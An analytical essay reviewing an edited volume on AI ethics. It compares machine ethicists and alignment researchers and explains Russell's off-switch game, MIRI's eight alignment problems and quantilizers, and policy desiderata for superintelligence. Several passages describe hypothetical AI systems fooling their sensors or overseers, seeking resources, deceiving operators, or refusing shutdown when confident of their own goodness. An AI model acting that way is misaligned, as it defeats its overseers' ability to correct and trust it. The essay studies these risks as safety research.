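Liao mostly kept the conference's sessions together. All three speakers from the session on building morality into machines are in Part I. Asaro and Devlin, who had spoken on specific technologies, are in Part II. Four of the six speakers from Saturday morning's session on human values are in Part III, along with Bostrom. The three authors from the session on moral status are in Part IV, along with Schneider, who was on the closing panel.

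The opening session on general issues is the only session of talks with no corresponding part in the book. Dignum spoke after Bostrom in that session, but she is not in the book and Bostrom is in Part III, so machine ethicists and AI risk researchers appear together in only one of the book's four parts. Wallach is the only machine ethicist in that part, as he was on the Saturday morning in 2016. Vallor is a philosopher who had written mainly about the virtues people need to live well with new technology.

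The other nine authors in Part III came from AI risk research, while none of the ten authors in Part I worked at an institute devoted to AI risk. This is a little surprising, since the title of Part I would also suit much of what alignment researchers do. An engineer who wants a machine to pursue what people value has to build something like ethics into it. Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch could have appeared beside Rossi and her colleagues, who want to model the preferences and ethical priorities of a system's users.

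Liao divided Parts II and III by time, into the near future and the long term, but Parts I and IV by topic, so a chapter about getting values into a superintelligence fits both Part I and Part III. The alignment researchers' chapters went into Part III, the part on superintelligence, and so did Wallach and Vallor's. Wallach and Vallor write about moral machines, the subject of Part I, but say in their abstract that they are concerned with the safety of human-level and superintelligent systems.

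The one real advantage of placing it there was that readers could compare the two groups' work directly. Someone who reads Part III in order finds 90 pages by AI risk researchers, then, from page 383, an attack on the approach to alignment that many of them share, and then Petersen's chapter, which returns to how a machine might learn values. The two groups' work appears side by side nowhere else in the book.

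Wallach's own title also changed. In 2016 he spoke on "Moral Machines: From Machine Ethics to Value Alignment". His chapter's title starts from value alignment and moves on to "embodied virtue". Two chapter titles in the book contain "alignment", but none contains "machine ethics", the name of his old field. Despite his complaint at the conference, by 2020 he was using the engineers' term as his starting point, though he did so to criticise it.

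The 110 pages between Parts I and III cover other topics. James, a philosopher, recommends a basic income as a precaution against mass unemployment. Asaro wants autonomous weapons to stay under human control, and gives moral rights and duties priority over utilitarian reasons. O'Neil, a data scientist, and Gunn, a philosopher, propose an "ethical matrix" to help designers see whose interests an algorithm affects. Devlin thinks that sex technology could give people more satisfying lives if designers take care over consent and data security, but that sex robots should not be shaped like women. None of these authors belongs to either group. Their chapters separate Railton's on moral learning from Petersen's on machines that learn values, which a reader might want to compare.

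Part IV is more closely connected to Part III than the arrangement suggests. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that an AI which deserves as much moral consideration as a human being should have its own values, which need not be human ones. Alignment researchers want an advanced AI to share, or at least serve, human aims. If a machine could be both superintelligent and conscious, its designers might not be able to satisfy both demands. The AI risk researchers Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also discuss the fair treatment and political representation of artificial beings.

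### What the reference lists can show

The contents page doesn't show whether contributors had read each other's work. Railton's chapter is a useful test case because he is neither a machine ethicist nor an AI risk researcher, and he had heard both groups at the conference. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton 2020) lists 104 references by a simple count, most of them about psychology, neuroscience or moral philosophy. One, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is a work of AI risk research, and none is a work of machine ethics. Three are by other contributors to the book: *Superintelligence*, a book by Kamm on when it is permissible to harm people, and a paper that Liao co-wrote on a version of the trolley problem.

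None of these is a cross-citation under the definition used for both groups, since Railton is in neither. The reference to Bostrom is also slight. Railton attaches it to the word "super-intelligences" in a sentence about machines that will arrive before them. He returns to the threat of superintelligence in his closing paragraph without citing anyone for the idea.

In the chapter's last note, however, Railton thanks ten people for very helpful discussions at the NYU conference: Block, the philosopher Paul Boghossian, Bostrom, Chalmers, Dhar, LeCun, Liao, Russell, Wallach and Wolfram. The list includes two AI risk researchers and one machine ethicist. He cites only two of the ten, Bostrom and Liao.

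Some of those conversations may have influenced the chapter without being cited in it. Railton writes that it may be important for a machine to be somewhat uncertain about the goals people give it, so that it notices evidence of harm and can stop to ask for advice. Russell is well known for a similar idea, but Railton gives no source and might have reached it independently. He also uses the term "machine ethics" and recommends a design very similar to the bottom-up one that Wallach and Allen had described, without citing them.

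He also does not cite other contributors to Part I when their subjects overlap with his. He reports asking his students at the University of Michigan whether a self-driving car should swerve to save five pedestrians if this would kill its passenger. Over several years, the share who approved rose from 35% to 65%. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan were well known for surveys on the same dilemma, and their chapter begins 46 pages after this passage, but he does not name them in his notes. Philosophers often cite little work outside their own literature, so neglect of the other group's work may be part of a more general habit.

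One chapter is not enough to establish which way citations run across the book. The same count would be needed for the other nine chapters in Parts I and III, by Kamm; Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan; Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable; Wolfram; Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn; Russell; Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch; Wallach and Vallor; and Petersen. Counts from preprints would be less reliable, because authors often add and remove references before a book goes to press.

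The arguments suggest that philosophers and ethicists were responding to alignment researchers more than the reverse. Wallach and Vallor criticise value alignment at length, Petersen takes up the problem that Bostrom made famous, and Railton doubts that machines should simply "align themselves" with the preferences of the people around them. Kaufman's summaries of the chapters by Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and their co-authors mention no reply to machine ethicists, but the summaries are only a few lines long and could easily have left one out.

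### Liao's introduction

Liao's introduction covers much more ground than the chapters. John Symons, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, calls it excellent and notes that Liao aimed to pick out central themes in "broad strokes". According to Kaufman, Liao sorts the ethical problems of AI by their cause. Some arise because the technology works well, which leaves people vulnerable. A platform that can predict its users can also manipulate them, face recognition makes surveillance cheap, deepfakes make false speech look real, and fast software replaces workers. Other problems arise because machine learning works badly or obscurely, as when a system reproduces the bias in its data or nobody can explain its results.

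This division cuts across the book's four parts. Mass unemployment in Part II and superintelligence in Part III both seem to belong among the dangers of machines that work well. Alignment is harder to place, because the danger is a machine that is extremely capable but has a faulty goal. Liao's scheme could therefore have connected the near future with the long term, and machine ethics with alignment, but neither reviewer reports that he used it to compare the two fields. Kaufman says Liao's central question was how to make AI systems fair and free of accidental bias, and that Liao also asked whether AI systems could have moral status.

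All of Part IV is about moral status, including Liao's own chapter. No chapter is devoted to bias, although it was apparently the editor's main question.

### What reviewers made of the book

J. A. Stever, in the library magazine *Choice*, judged every article first-rate and thought that the four-part arrangement "advances the argument organically". Schweitzer's page quotes this review alongside several endorsements, so it is hardly a balanced sample of opinion. The praise for the arrangement is also hard to accept, because the discussion of how machines might acquire values stops at the end of Part I and resumes more than 100 pages later. Tina Eliassi-Rad, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, endorsed the book as "an outstanding collaborative exchange between AI researchers and philosophers". Wallach and Vallor's critique is only half of such an exchange, because no chapter in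 the table looks like an answer from an alignment researcher.

Kaufman was less favorable, objecting that all five chapters in Part I attribute agency to AI systems, which she said lack it because they are only statistical models. In support, she cited Wallach and Allen on functional morality and Bostrom and Yudkowsky on moral status. This brought the two groups together in a single paragraph, but she conflated whether a machine can make moral decisions with whether people owe it any moral consideration. These are separate questions, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about the second.

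She was harsher about Part III. She said there was no scientific evidence that its predictions would or would not come true, and ended by recommending that people concentrate on the short and medium term and leave the long term to science fiction. But if there is no evidence either way, there is no more reason to dismiss the predictions than to believe them. She was also writing in spring 2021, before large language models made many people reconsider how quickly AI could improve.

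The fullest assessment of the book is by Symons, in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He cites work from 2024, so he was writing at least four years after the book came out. He calls it a landmark and finds lasting value in its discussions of the field's theoretical foundations, superintelligence and moral status. He considers some of the predictions about superintelligence unrealistic, but he gives a good defence of discussing it anyway. Early modern philosophers used the state of nature, an imagined life without government, to think about real politics, and Symons thinks imagining a superintelligent future can help in a similar way. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, for example, ask what rich countries would owe poorer ones after an enormous AI-driven boom, a question that also applies to ordinary economic growth.

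Symons says the book's most serious weakness is in Part II. It is supposed to be about the near term, but it has no paper on privacy, bias, opacity, trust, fairness or explainability. He allows that O'Neil and Gunn come close, although their main purpose is to recommend a method. The criticism is fair, even allowing for hindsight. Symons himself says that the social effects of large language models were barely perceptible to the contributors, which excuses them for not discussing chatbots. But O'Neil had made her name with a book about harmful algorithms in 2016, so the problems he lists, including privacy, were familiar well before the Liao volume went to press.

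Symons also complains that many of the authors deny that moral philosophy is directly useful for building AI. His examples come from Part I, where one would most expect moral philosophy to be used. Rossi and her co-authors write that they "do not seek to make normative judgments". Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warn that people who dislike a machine's moral principles may opt out of using it. Symons includes Railton because Railton thinks philosophers still disagree about the fundamental principles of ethics. This is unfair, because Railton draws on Aristotle, Hume and W. D. Ross to explain how people manage without agreed principles.

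Symons also misreads Railton when he says that Railton accepts value alignment as a goal and thinks of moral agency as conforming to a community's judgements. Railton stresses that children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. Symons makes a better point about moral learning, which is that somebody has to choose what a machine learns from. He asks whether an AI should learn sexual ethics from a pornography site or racial politics from an extremist forum. Choosing the training data is a moral decision, so philosophers still have work to do even if the machine learns its ethics by example.

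Symons's other main complaint is that the book neglects technical responses to ethical problems. His example is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to data so that researchers can study a group without being able to tell whether any particular person is in it. But the book does contain technical work, including a chapter in which Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch set out eight areas of research towards reliable advanced systems. Symons discusses neither that chapter nor Russell's.

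## What do the AI risk chapters in the Liao volume propose?

Part III of the Liao volume opens with three chapters by AI risk researchers: one on public policy, one on the kind of objective a machine should have, and one on unsolved technical problems. This section starts with the second, Russell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), because the danger it describes, a very capable machine with a faulty objective, underlies the other two.

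### Russell's uncertain machine

Almost all AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traced the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and not ends. He found the same pattern in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics, where someone chooses a quantity to minimise or maximise.

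The standard model works well for Go, where the rules define winning. Elsewhere, people leave things they care about out of the objective. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's mathematical reason why this is dangerous. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a passenger tells a self-driving car only to minimise the time to the airport, the objective covers neither comfort nor pedestrian safety, and the fastest way to drive sacrifices both. Russell compared this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

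In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell says people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. He wants machines to learn people's underlying preferences by observing human behavior.

Russell's subtitle, "A Binary Approach", presumably refers to the "binary coupling between machines and humans" that he described after the book came out, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022). He contrasts this with a "unary standard model", in which the machine pursues its objective alone. In the binary version, the objective belongs to the person, and the machine has to pursue it without being sure what it is.

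Russell (2017), in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, described the coupling as a two-player game between a human and a robot. The human knows the value function, which gives every outcome a score, and usually acts according to it. The robot tries to maximise the function without knowing it. Because both players receive the same payoff, the robot has an incentive to ask questions before it acts, and the human has an incentive to teach it. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, a machine only watches someone's behaviour and works out which objective would explain it.

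The best-known argument for this design is about an off switch. Russell's lecture slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, present it alongside three principles: the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the evidence about them. The abstract of Russell's chapter does not mention the off-switch argument.

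Here is an example with numbers. A household robot is about to clear out an attic. It gives a 60% chance that its owner would be pleased, which would be worth 40 points to her, and a 40% chance that the boxes contain family photographs, in which case clearing them out would cost her 30 points. The robot has three options:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = 12.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
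- If it announces the plan and lets the owner switch it off, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24, because she stops it only when the plan is bad.

The robot therefore does best by letting her control the switch. The gain of 12 points over acting at once equals the expected harm that she prevents. In general, if U is the unknown value of the plan to the owner, acting is worth the average of U, while deferring is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which can never be lower. The robot therefore has a reason to protect its off switch, whereas a machine that only maximises paperclips has a reason to disable it.

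However, the argument depends on the robot being unsure what its owner wants. If the robot is 99% sure that the owner would be pleased, deferring is worth only 0.3 points more than acting, and a short delay could outweigh that gain. If it is completely sure, deferring gains nothing. Taylor and colleagues made this the main objection in 2016, arguing that a machine that was ever confidently wrong would at once regain the usual incentives to resist its operators. They imagined a system that became sure people care only about the sensation of pleasure, because of a slight error in how it learned values. It might then gather enormous resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

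Russell could reply that a well-designed machine should never become certain, but this is hard to guarantee. A machine that learns by comparing hypotheses can become very confident in the best one it has even if none is right, and people do not know how to write a list of hypotheses that is sure to include the truth about human preferences.

The owner also has to be a good judge. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e in each case, deferring is worth 24 − 36e points. This falls below 12 once she is wrong more than a third of the time, and the robot would then do better to ignore her. The same problem arises if the robot knows something important that she does not. Researchers are still working on this. Russell's dblp page, *Stuart Russell 0001*, lists a 2025 conference paper he wrote with five others, "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game", whose title indicates a version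 of the game in which the players cannot see everything.

Russell avoids choosing a moral theory for the machine. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reported that Russell had objected to one of Gardels's essays as a strawman version of alignment, and presented Russell's reply under the line that "putting values" in machines is risky. But a machine that only satisfies preferences still needs a view about what is good. Russell's view is close to preference utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one that satisfies people's preferences most. Some people have cruel preferences, and when two people want incompatible things, the machine needs a rule for weighing them, which it can't learn by watching them. Ethics enters Russell's technical problem as a set of facts about people, because the machine's main task is to find out what they care about. Wallach and Vallor object to this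 treatment of ethics in their chapter.

### Eight research problems

Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch also wanted machines to learn what people value, but they put at least as much effort into designs that would stay safe if the learning went wrong. Their chapter began as a report that their employer, MIRI, announced in *New paper* (2016) that July, three months before the NYU conference. The abstract of the chapter, Taylor's *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems* (2020), has the same eight research areas. The chapter therefore records what looked promising before large language models, when the latest successes of machine learning were in Atari games and Go.

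In the report, Taylor and colleagues divided the work into value specification, which means stating the right objective, and error tolerance, which means avoiding disaster when the stated objective is slightly wrong. They set a high standard for both. A solution should not depend on the machine's ignorance of some fact that it could discover, and they had in mind guarantees that after a certain period a system would make no significant mistakes at all. These are the eight problems:

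1. *Inductive ambiguity identification*: a system should notice when its training data do not settle how to treat a new case, and ask.
2. *Robust human imitation*: a system should do what a trusted person would have done, given time to think.
3. *Informed oversight*: an overseer should be able to judge what a system has done. This is hard even for an overseer who is cleverer than the machine. If a program writes a novel, for example, a reader may not notice that it is plagiarised.
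4. *Generalizable environmental goals*: a system should pursue a state of the world, not a reading on its sensors.
5. *Conservative concepts*: a system should learn a concept without its freak cases. A machine that makes screwdrivers should not make extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper.
6. *Impact measures*: a system should avoid unintended side effects but still produce the intended ones. If engineers simply penalise all change, a machine might build a house and then keep the owner out, because living there would change the owner's life.
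7. *Mild optimization*: a system should achieve its goal fairly well and then stop trying.
8. *Averting instrumental incentives*: a system should have no reason to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

MIRI grouped the first three as ways to make a system safer by reducing its autonomy. Such a system would serve what its users want in the short term instead of pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

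The report illustrates the first problem with an old, possibly untrue story about an army program trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It performed very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the program had learned to recognise the weather rather than the tanks.

One possible remedy is the "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) method. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far, such as "Soviet tanks have a certain shape" and "Soviet tanks are in bright pictures", and answers only when they all agree. If it is shown an American tank in sunshine, the shape hypothesis implies "American" and the brightness hypothesis implies "Soviet", so the learner asks a person. The person says "American", and the learner discards the brightness hypothesis. If the learner starts with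 N definite hypotheses and one of them is true, it never makes a mistake and asks at most N − 1 questions, because each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis.

This is close to the guarantee that Taylor and colleagues wanted, but it holds only under very strict conditions. Researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is true. The value learner that became sure about opiates would not have asked anyone, because its remaining hypotheses would all have agreed.

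Environmental goals are harder to specify, and Taylor and colleagues only sketched an approach. Suppose engineers want a machine to put a sandwich in a room. They could reward it when a camera shows a sandwich, a scale gives the right weight and a person presses a button. But the machine would earn the same reward by showing the camera a photograph, putting a rock on the scale and tricking the person into pressing the button. Better sensors only postpone the problem, because a more capable machine may find a way to fool those too.

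They suggested putting a real sandwich in the room and recording how the machine represents the world at that moment. Call this state G. The machine then compresses each state S into a short list of features, φ(S), and scores it by how close its features are to those of G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

The score now depends on which features the machine chooses. If they help it predict what it will observe next, the photograph should score badly, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. But the machine could still succeed with a more extreme trick, by connecting its own sensors to a virtual world where every future observation is what a real sandwich would produce.

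To rule this out, they proposed that features should change only slowly. Just before the machine enters the virtual world, it can still see that there is no sandwich, so its features are far from those of G. If features cannot jump, they must still be far from those of G a moment later. This is clever, but it may also rule out real sandwiches, since the arrival of a real sandwich is a sudden change too. Taylor and colleagues said the idea needed more work before anyone could state it formally.

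### Mild optimization and quantilizers

A machine that pursues its goal as hard as possible can be dangerous even when that goal has a limit. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that has to make only 1,000 paperclips. It might use every resource it can get to make sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors work.

Bostrom had suggested a machine that accepts the first plan it finds that is good enough. This helps only if the machine considers modest plans first. If it is asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, it might first consider a plan to make as many as physically possible, and that plan is good enough.

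Taylor had proposed an alternative in 2015, which she called a quantilizer. It ranks a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by how likely they are to succeed, then picks one at random from the best fraction, q.

Suppose, for instance, that an assistant has to raise money for a school, and that human fundraisers would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability. One plan is a fraud, which raises the most money but does 1,000 units of harm. The others are harmless. A human fundraiser therefore causes 1 unit of harm on average. The result for a quantilizer depends on q:

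| q | Plans it picks from | Chance that it picks the fraud | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | Certain | 1,000 |

In general, a quantilizer's expected harm is never more than 1/q times the ordinary level. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by its harm, and a quantilizer either discards an action or makes it more probable by a factor of at most 1/q. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plan is the fraud. The assistant gets better at raising money as q falls, but at q = 0.1% it is an ordinary maximiser that always chooses the fraud.

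Taylor and colleagues justified the design by assuming that ordinary actions do little harm on average, but that engineers don't know how the harm is distributed. If it is distributed in the worst possible way, quantilizing is the best strategy for getting results while limiting harm.

They admitted that choosing the ordinary actions is difficult. Random ones must be safe, and the best 1% must be good enough to solve the task. This could work for fundraising, but few ordinary human actions are steps towards a cure for Parkinson's disease, so a quantilizer might be safe but useless. The bound also weakens when a machine acts repeatedly. If a disaster requires two particular choices, and the machine quantilizes each one separately at 1%, the disaster can become 10,000 times more likely rather than 100. Even a factor of 100 may be too much for an irreversible catastrophe.

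The report also suggested testing mild optimization by building video games with glitches that a clever player can exploit, then looking for AI designs that score well without using the glitches.

Some of the eight problems have lasted better than the solutions proposed for them. Alignment researchers who train neural networks by reward still worry about systems that exploit errors in the reward, a problem closely related to the sandwich problem. They also worry about systems that seek power or avoid shutdown, which is part of the eighth problem. Two 2025 papers on the dblp list bear on these problems, though neither is evidence that anyone still works on quantilizers. The paper on the off-switch game is about the eighth problem. The other, by Jiahai Feng, Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, is about monitoring how language models internally represent the state of the world. It is relevant to informed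 oversight because Taylor and colleagues hoped that overseers could examine a system's reasons as well as its actions.

Taylor and colleagues assume no moral theory. Their standard is "the interests of the operators", and most of the eight problems would be the same whether the operators were kind or cruel. They do see a moral difficulty in learning from human behaviour, because inverse reinforcement learning treats people as if they were pursuing a consistent objective, when they are often irrational, ignorant, incompetent and immoral. But their own proposal to imitate a trusted human requires somebody to decide whom to trust. They treat that decision as separate from the engineering, much as Yudkowsky did at the conference when he put alignment before the question of who would control the machine.

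### A policy for people who disagree

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what people should want from governments, companies and international bodies if superintelligence were on the way. They treated its arrival as an assumption and invited readers who rejected it to read the chapter as an intellectual exercise. Symons considered some of the chapter's predictions unrealistic.

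People disagree about politics, so Bostrom and colleagues asked which way each person's existing view should move. Conclusions drawn from a single theory of justice would give people who reject that theory no reason to listen. Bostrom and colleagues called their method a "vector field" approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, as a weather map does to show the wind. In the chapter, each point is a political or moral position, and the arrow gives the direction in which superintelligence should shift it.

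They used economic equality as an example. If someone now gives equality importance X, that person should give it importance f(X) under the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, where the function f depends on those circumstances. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. If it added 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, a libertarian at 1 would move to 3 and a socialist at 7 would move to 9. They would still disagree, but both would want policy to move in the same direction.

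This helps only if f has a simple pattern. If f had to map each ideology separately, it would only be a lookup table. Bostrom and colleagues also excluded some patterns, such as a greater emphasis on attacks. Superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want that emphasis as a general policy.

They found 12 desiderata, or desirable features of policy, and arranged them in four groups:

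| Group | Special circumstances | Desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous technological opportunity, AI risk, possible failures of global coordination, turbulence | Expeditious progress; AI safety; conditional stabilization; non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Risks that fall on everyone, reshuffling of wealth and power, ignorance of who will win, vast wealth | Universal benefit; epsilon-magnanimity; continuity |
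| Population | Digital minds that may have interests and can multiply quickly | Mind crime prevention; population policy |
| Process | New and technical questions, a fast pace, norms that may stop working | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

Efficiency concerns the total benefit available. The most controversial item is conditional stabilization, the proposal that somebody should be able to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen because countries failed to cooperate, perhaps with intensive global surveillance or a single authority over the whole world.

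Bostrom and colleagues argued for universal benefit on grounds of fairness, since everyone who would share the risk of extinction from AI should also share the gains if things go well, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They thought the same principle might apply to other activities that endanger people without their consent, provided that it didn't discourage useful experiments.

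Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical term for a very small quantity, means giving away a tiny share of a vast fortune. To give every person $40,000 a year using only 5% of world income, at the 2018 population, world income would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2018 level, which takes about six doublings. In so rich a world, it would matter a great deal that a wealthy state gave something, but little whether it gave 0.1% or 10% of its income. Epsilon-magnanimity suits the vector field approach well because even people who care very little about the poor, or about animals, could accept it.

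Digital minds raise problems that existing institutions can't handle. If a program is the moral equal of a human being, denying it a vote seems unfair, but it could copy itself a million times before an election. Democracies would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let anyone who can afford more copies buy political power.

The section on process applies similar reasoning to consent. Many deals are acceptable only because both sides agreed to them. If an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, agreement would no longer show that a deal was fair, and people might need their own AI adviser for their consent to count.

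Bostrom and colleagues claim to be only "somewhat neutral" between moral views, which is about right. Universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity would appeal to people with very different politics, but conditional stabilization would not appeal to someone who thinks a permanent world authority is itself a catastrophe. The approach also gives more guidance on which direction policy should move than on how far. Expeditious progress and AI safety can conflict, and the right balance depends on how much someone cares about living to see the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this varies with a person's values, but a government cannot decide what to do without knowing how much weight to give each goal.

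A LessWrong user made a related complaint in *notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent ai*. Bostrom and colleagues often say their list is incomplete, but the user could not tell what share of the important desiderata they thought they had found, or why it was worth listing them so early. The chapter leaves concrete policies to later research, so it is hard to test.

Bostrom and colleagues mostly treat ethics as a matter for institutions and leave the technical work to others. AI safety, which they define as making a superintelligence behave "as intended", is one of their 12 items. The exception is mind crime, their term for computations that are wrong in themselves, such as a program that contains a suffering mind. Developers may create and discard huge numbers of agents while training a system, and nobody knows how sophisticated those agents can become before they begin to feel something.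 A machine could therefore do serious wrong through its internal computations even if it obeyed perfectly. In a footnote, they say that an ideal solution to alignment would control a machine's internal behaviour as well as its actions, so that engineers could avoid such computations without losing much performance.

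## How do the ethicists in the Liao volume answer the alignment researchers?

Three chapters in the Liao volume respond to the alignment researchers, though only one of their four authors, Wallach, is a machine ethicist. He and Vallor want AI safety researchers to replace value alignment with a different long-term goal. Petersen accepts value alignment as the goal and works on a philosophical problem within it. Railton thinks machines should acquire ethics roughly as children do. All three chapters grew out of talks at the NYU conference.

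### Preferences and right action

Wallach and Vallor begin with the vocabulary of alignment researchers planning for superintelligence, who tend to describe a machine in terms of utility functions, goals, preferences and value optimizers. These concepts are convenient for computation, but Wallach and Vallor argue that they have no ethical significance of their own. A utility function only ranks outcomes, so it could describe a torturer as easily as a nurse.

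Their second premise is that watching people may reveal what an individual or a community prefers, but not "what is right, good, just, or appropriate". Symons quotes their statement of it with approval.

Suppose a household robot observes a family who talk over an elderly aunt and pay their own bills out of her savings. The robot correctly learns that the family wants this to continue, and becomes very good at helping. But if it has no concept of unfairness, it can't recognise that anything is wrong.

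Wallach and Vallor conclude that people can be sure a human-level or superintelligent system is safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character.

Alignment researchers can reply that people have moral preferences too. They feel guilty, complain about unfair treatment and give up money to punish cheats, so a machine that watched them for long enough would learn that they care about fairness. In Russell's version, the aunt's preferences would count along with her relatives'.

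This helps the aunt but is less useful when a whole community is wrong. A machine that learned its morals from the free citizens of a slave-owning society would learn that most of them accepted slavery. It would do better if it gave the slaves' preferences equal weight, but Wallach and Vallor are right that this is a moral decision somebody has to make before the learning starts.

How damaging Wallach and Vallor's objection is depends on what the machine is supposed to align with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The objection is very damaging if the target is revealed preferences, the ones people show by their choices. It is less damaging if the target is ideal preferences, the ones people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly.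 Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a target of this type. A slave owner who knew more and thought longer might have changed his mind, although nothing guarantees it.

### What virtue would demand of a machine

In a Carnegie Council podcast from January 2022, Wallach explained virtue ethics as an alternative to following rules or calculating consequences. Virtue ethicists think the right action is the one a person of good character would choose. Vallor added that people become virtuous only through practice. Somebody who keeps doing harm can't excuse it by saying "That's not who I am". She finds this idea in Confucian and Buddhist thought as well as in Aristotle. Wallach's interest in virtue ethics predates the podcast. *Moral machines* had already recommended looking beyond rules to virtue ethics, as Vallor noted in an earlier article.

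Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, explain that full virtue in Aristotle's sense has two main parts. Good character is a settled tendency to react to events in the right way and a general desire to act well. Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is the ability to work out what a particular situation requires. They borrow the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's example of nice teenagers, who have good character but lack practical wisdom. A nice teenager wants to do the right thing, and in familiar situations her habits are enough. But if the truth would hurt a friend, she may not know whether honesty or kindness matters more.

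In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz argues that fully general AI will need what cognitive scientists call embodied cognition, which is thinking that depends on having a body that acts in the world. He argues that this will lead AI to share human moral foundations such as sociality and the acknowledgement of shared resources. He therefore thinks that people worry too much about alignment.

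Wallach and Vallor seem to mean something less literal, that virtue should be part of how the machine perceives, wants and decides. The household robot would have to notice that the family was taking advantage of the aunt even if nobody had told it to look for this. It would have to care, at least in the sense that its decisions gave weight to how she was treated. It would need the judgement to decide whether to speak to the family, speak to her or wait. And it would have to behave the same way when nobody was checking.

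### Does safety require virtue?

The word "only" is the weak point in Wallach and Vallor's conclusion. Even if learning people's preferences is not enough, it does not follow that virtue is necessary. Engineers build safe dams and lifts without giving them moral character, and neither Russell's uncertain robot nor Taylor's quantilizer relies on it. Both designs have serious flaws, but Wallach and Vallor's conclusion holds only if every design without moral character fails.

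They could argue that restrictions cover only the cases that designers have thought of, and that a superintelligence will find others. Yudkowsky expresses the same worry with the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy". If restrictions won't work, the machine has to have the right goals. However, the MIRI researchers put so much effort into error tolerance because they expected the first attempt to give a machine the right goals to be slightly wrong, and the same could be true of a first attempt to make it virtuous.

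A virtuous machine might also be harder to control. Practical wisdom includes knowing when to break a rule, and good people sometimes disobey orders. A machine confident of its own goodness might refuse to shut down because it thinks it has excellent reasons to keep running, and a machine with slightly defective virtue might be just as confident. A perfectly obedient machine, though, would behave only as well as its owner. Wallach and Vallor want systems to be both safe and beneficial, but their argument is much more persuasive about benefit than about safety.

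It is also unclear whether virtue is easier to put into a machine than values. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) proposed that machines learn by imitating moral exemplars, and claimed that this can solve the value alignment problem. They added that a machine with temperance and friendship to humans would pose no control problem, because it would not want to improve itself without limit. But a machine that was a devoted friend and had an important task might want more power to help.

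Imitation is also learning from observation, so Wallach and Vallor's second premise applies to it. A recording of somebody's behaviour does not show that the person is worth imitating, so someone has to choose the exemplars. Wallach acknowledged in the podcast that virtue ethicists disagree about who deserves to be one and which virtues are central. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) was an attempt to express one exemplar-based theory, by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in formal logic. It began with the basic questions of when an agent is virtuous and what a virtue is.

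Groff and Symons deny that a machine can have practical wisdom. They say that the only rule for acting wisely is to do what a wise person would do, and that no programmer can turn this into code. A trained system acts on patterns in its examples or on rules its designers trained it to follow, so they think it can only decide arbitrarily which of two conflicting principles matters more. They grant, only for the sake of argument, that it might at most reach what they call "nice teenager level morality".

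If Groff and Symons are right, and Wallach and Vallor are also right, nobody can be sure that any superintelligence is safe, which would be a reason not to build one. Wallach came fairly close to this view in the podcast, where he said that virtues and similar qualities would be "very hard, if not impossible, to imbue in our technologies".

But Groff and Symons's argument has a gap. People also learn from a limited number of examples, and wise people can't write down a rule that covers everything they do. Without such a rule, programmers cannot write wisdom directly into a machine, but the machine might still be able to learn it. To close the gap, Groff and Symons treat practical wisdom as a rational power that does not reduce to regular sequences of events. They recognise that this requires a particular metaphysics, and many philosophers would reject it.

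### How would anyone recognise a virtuous machine?

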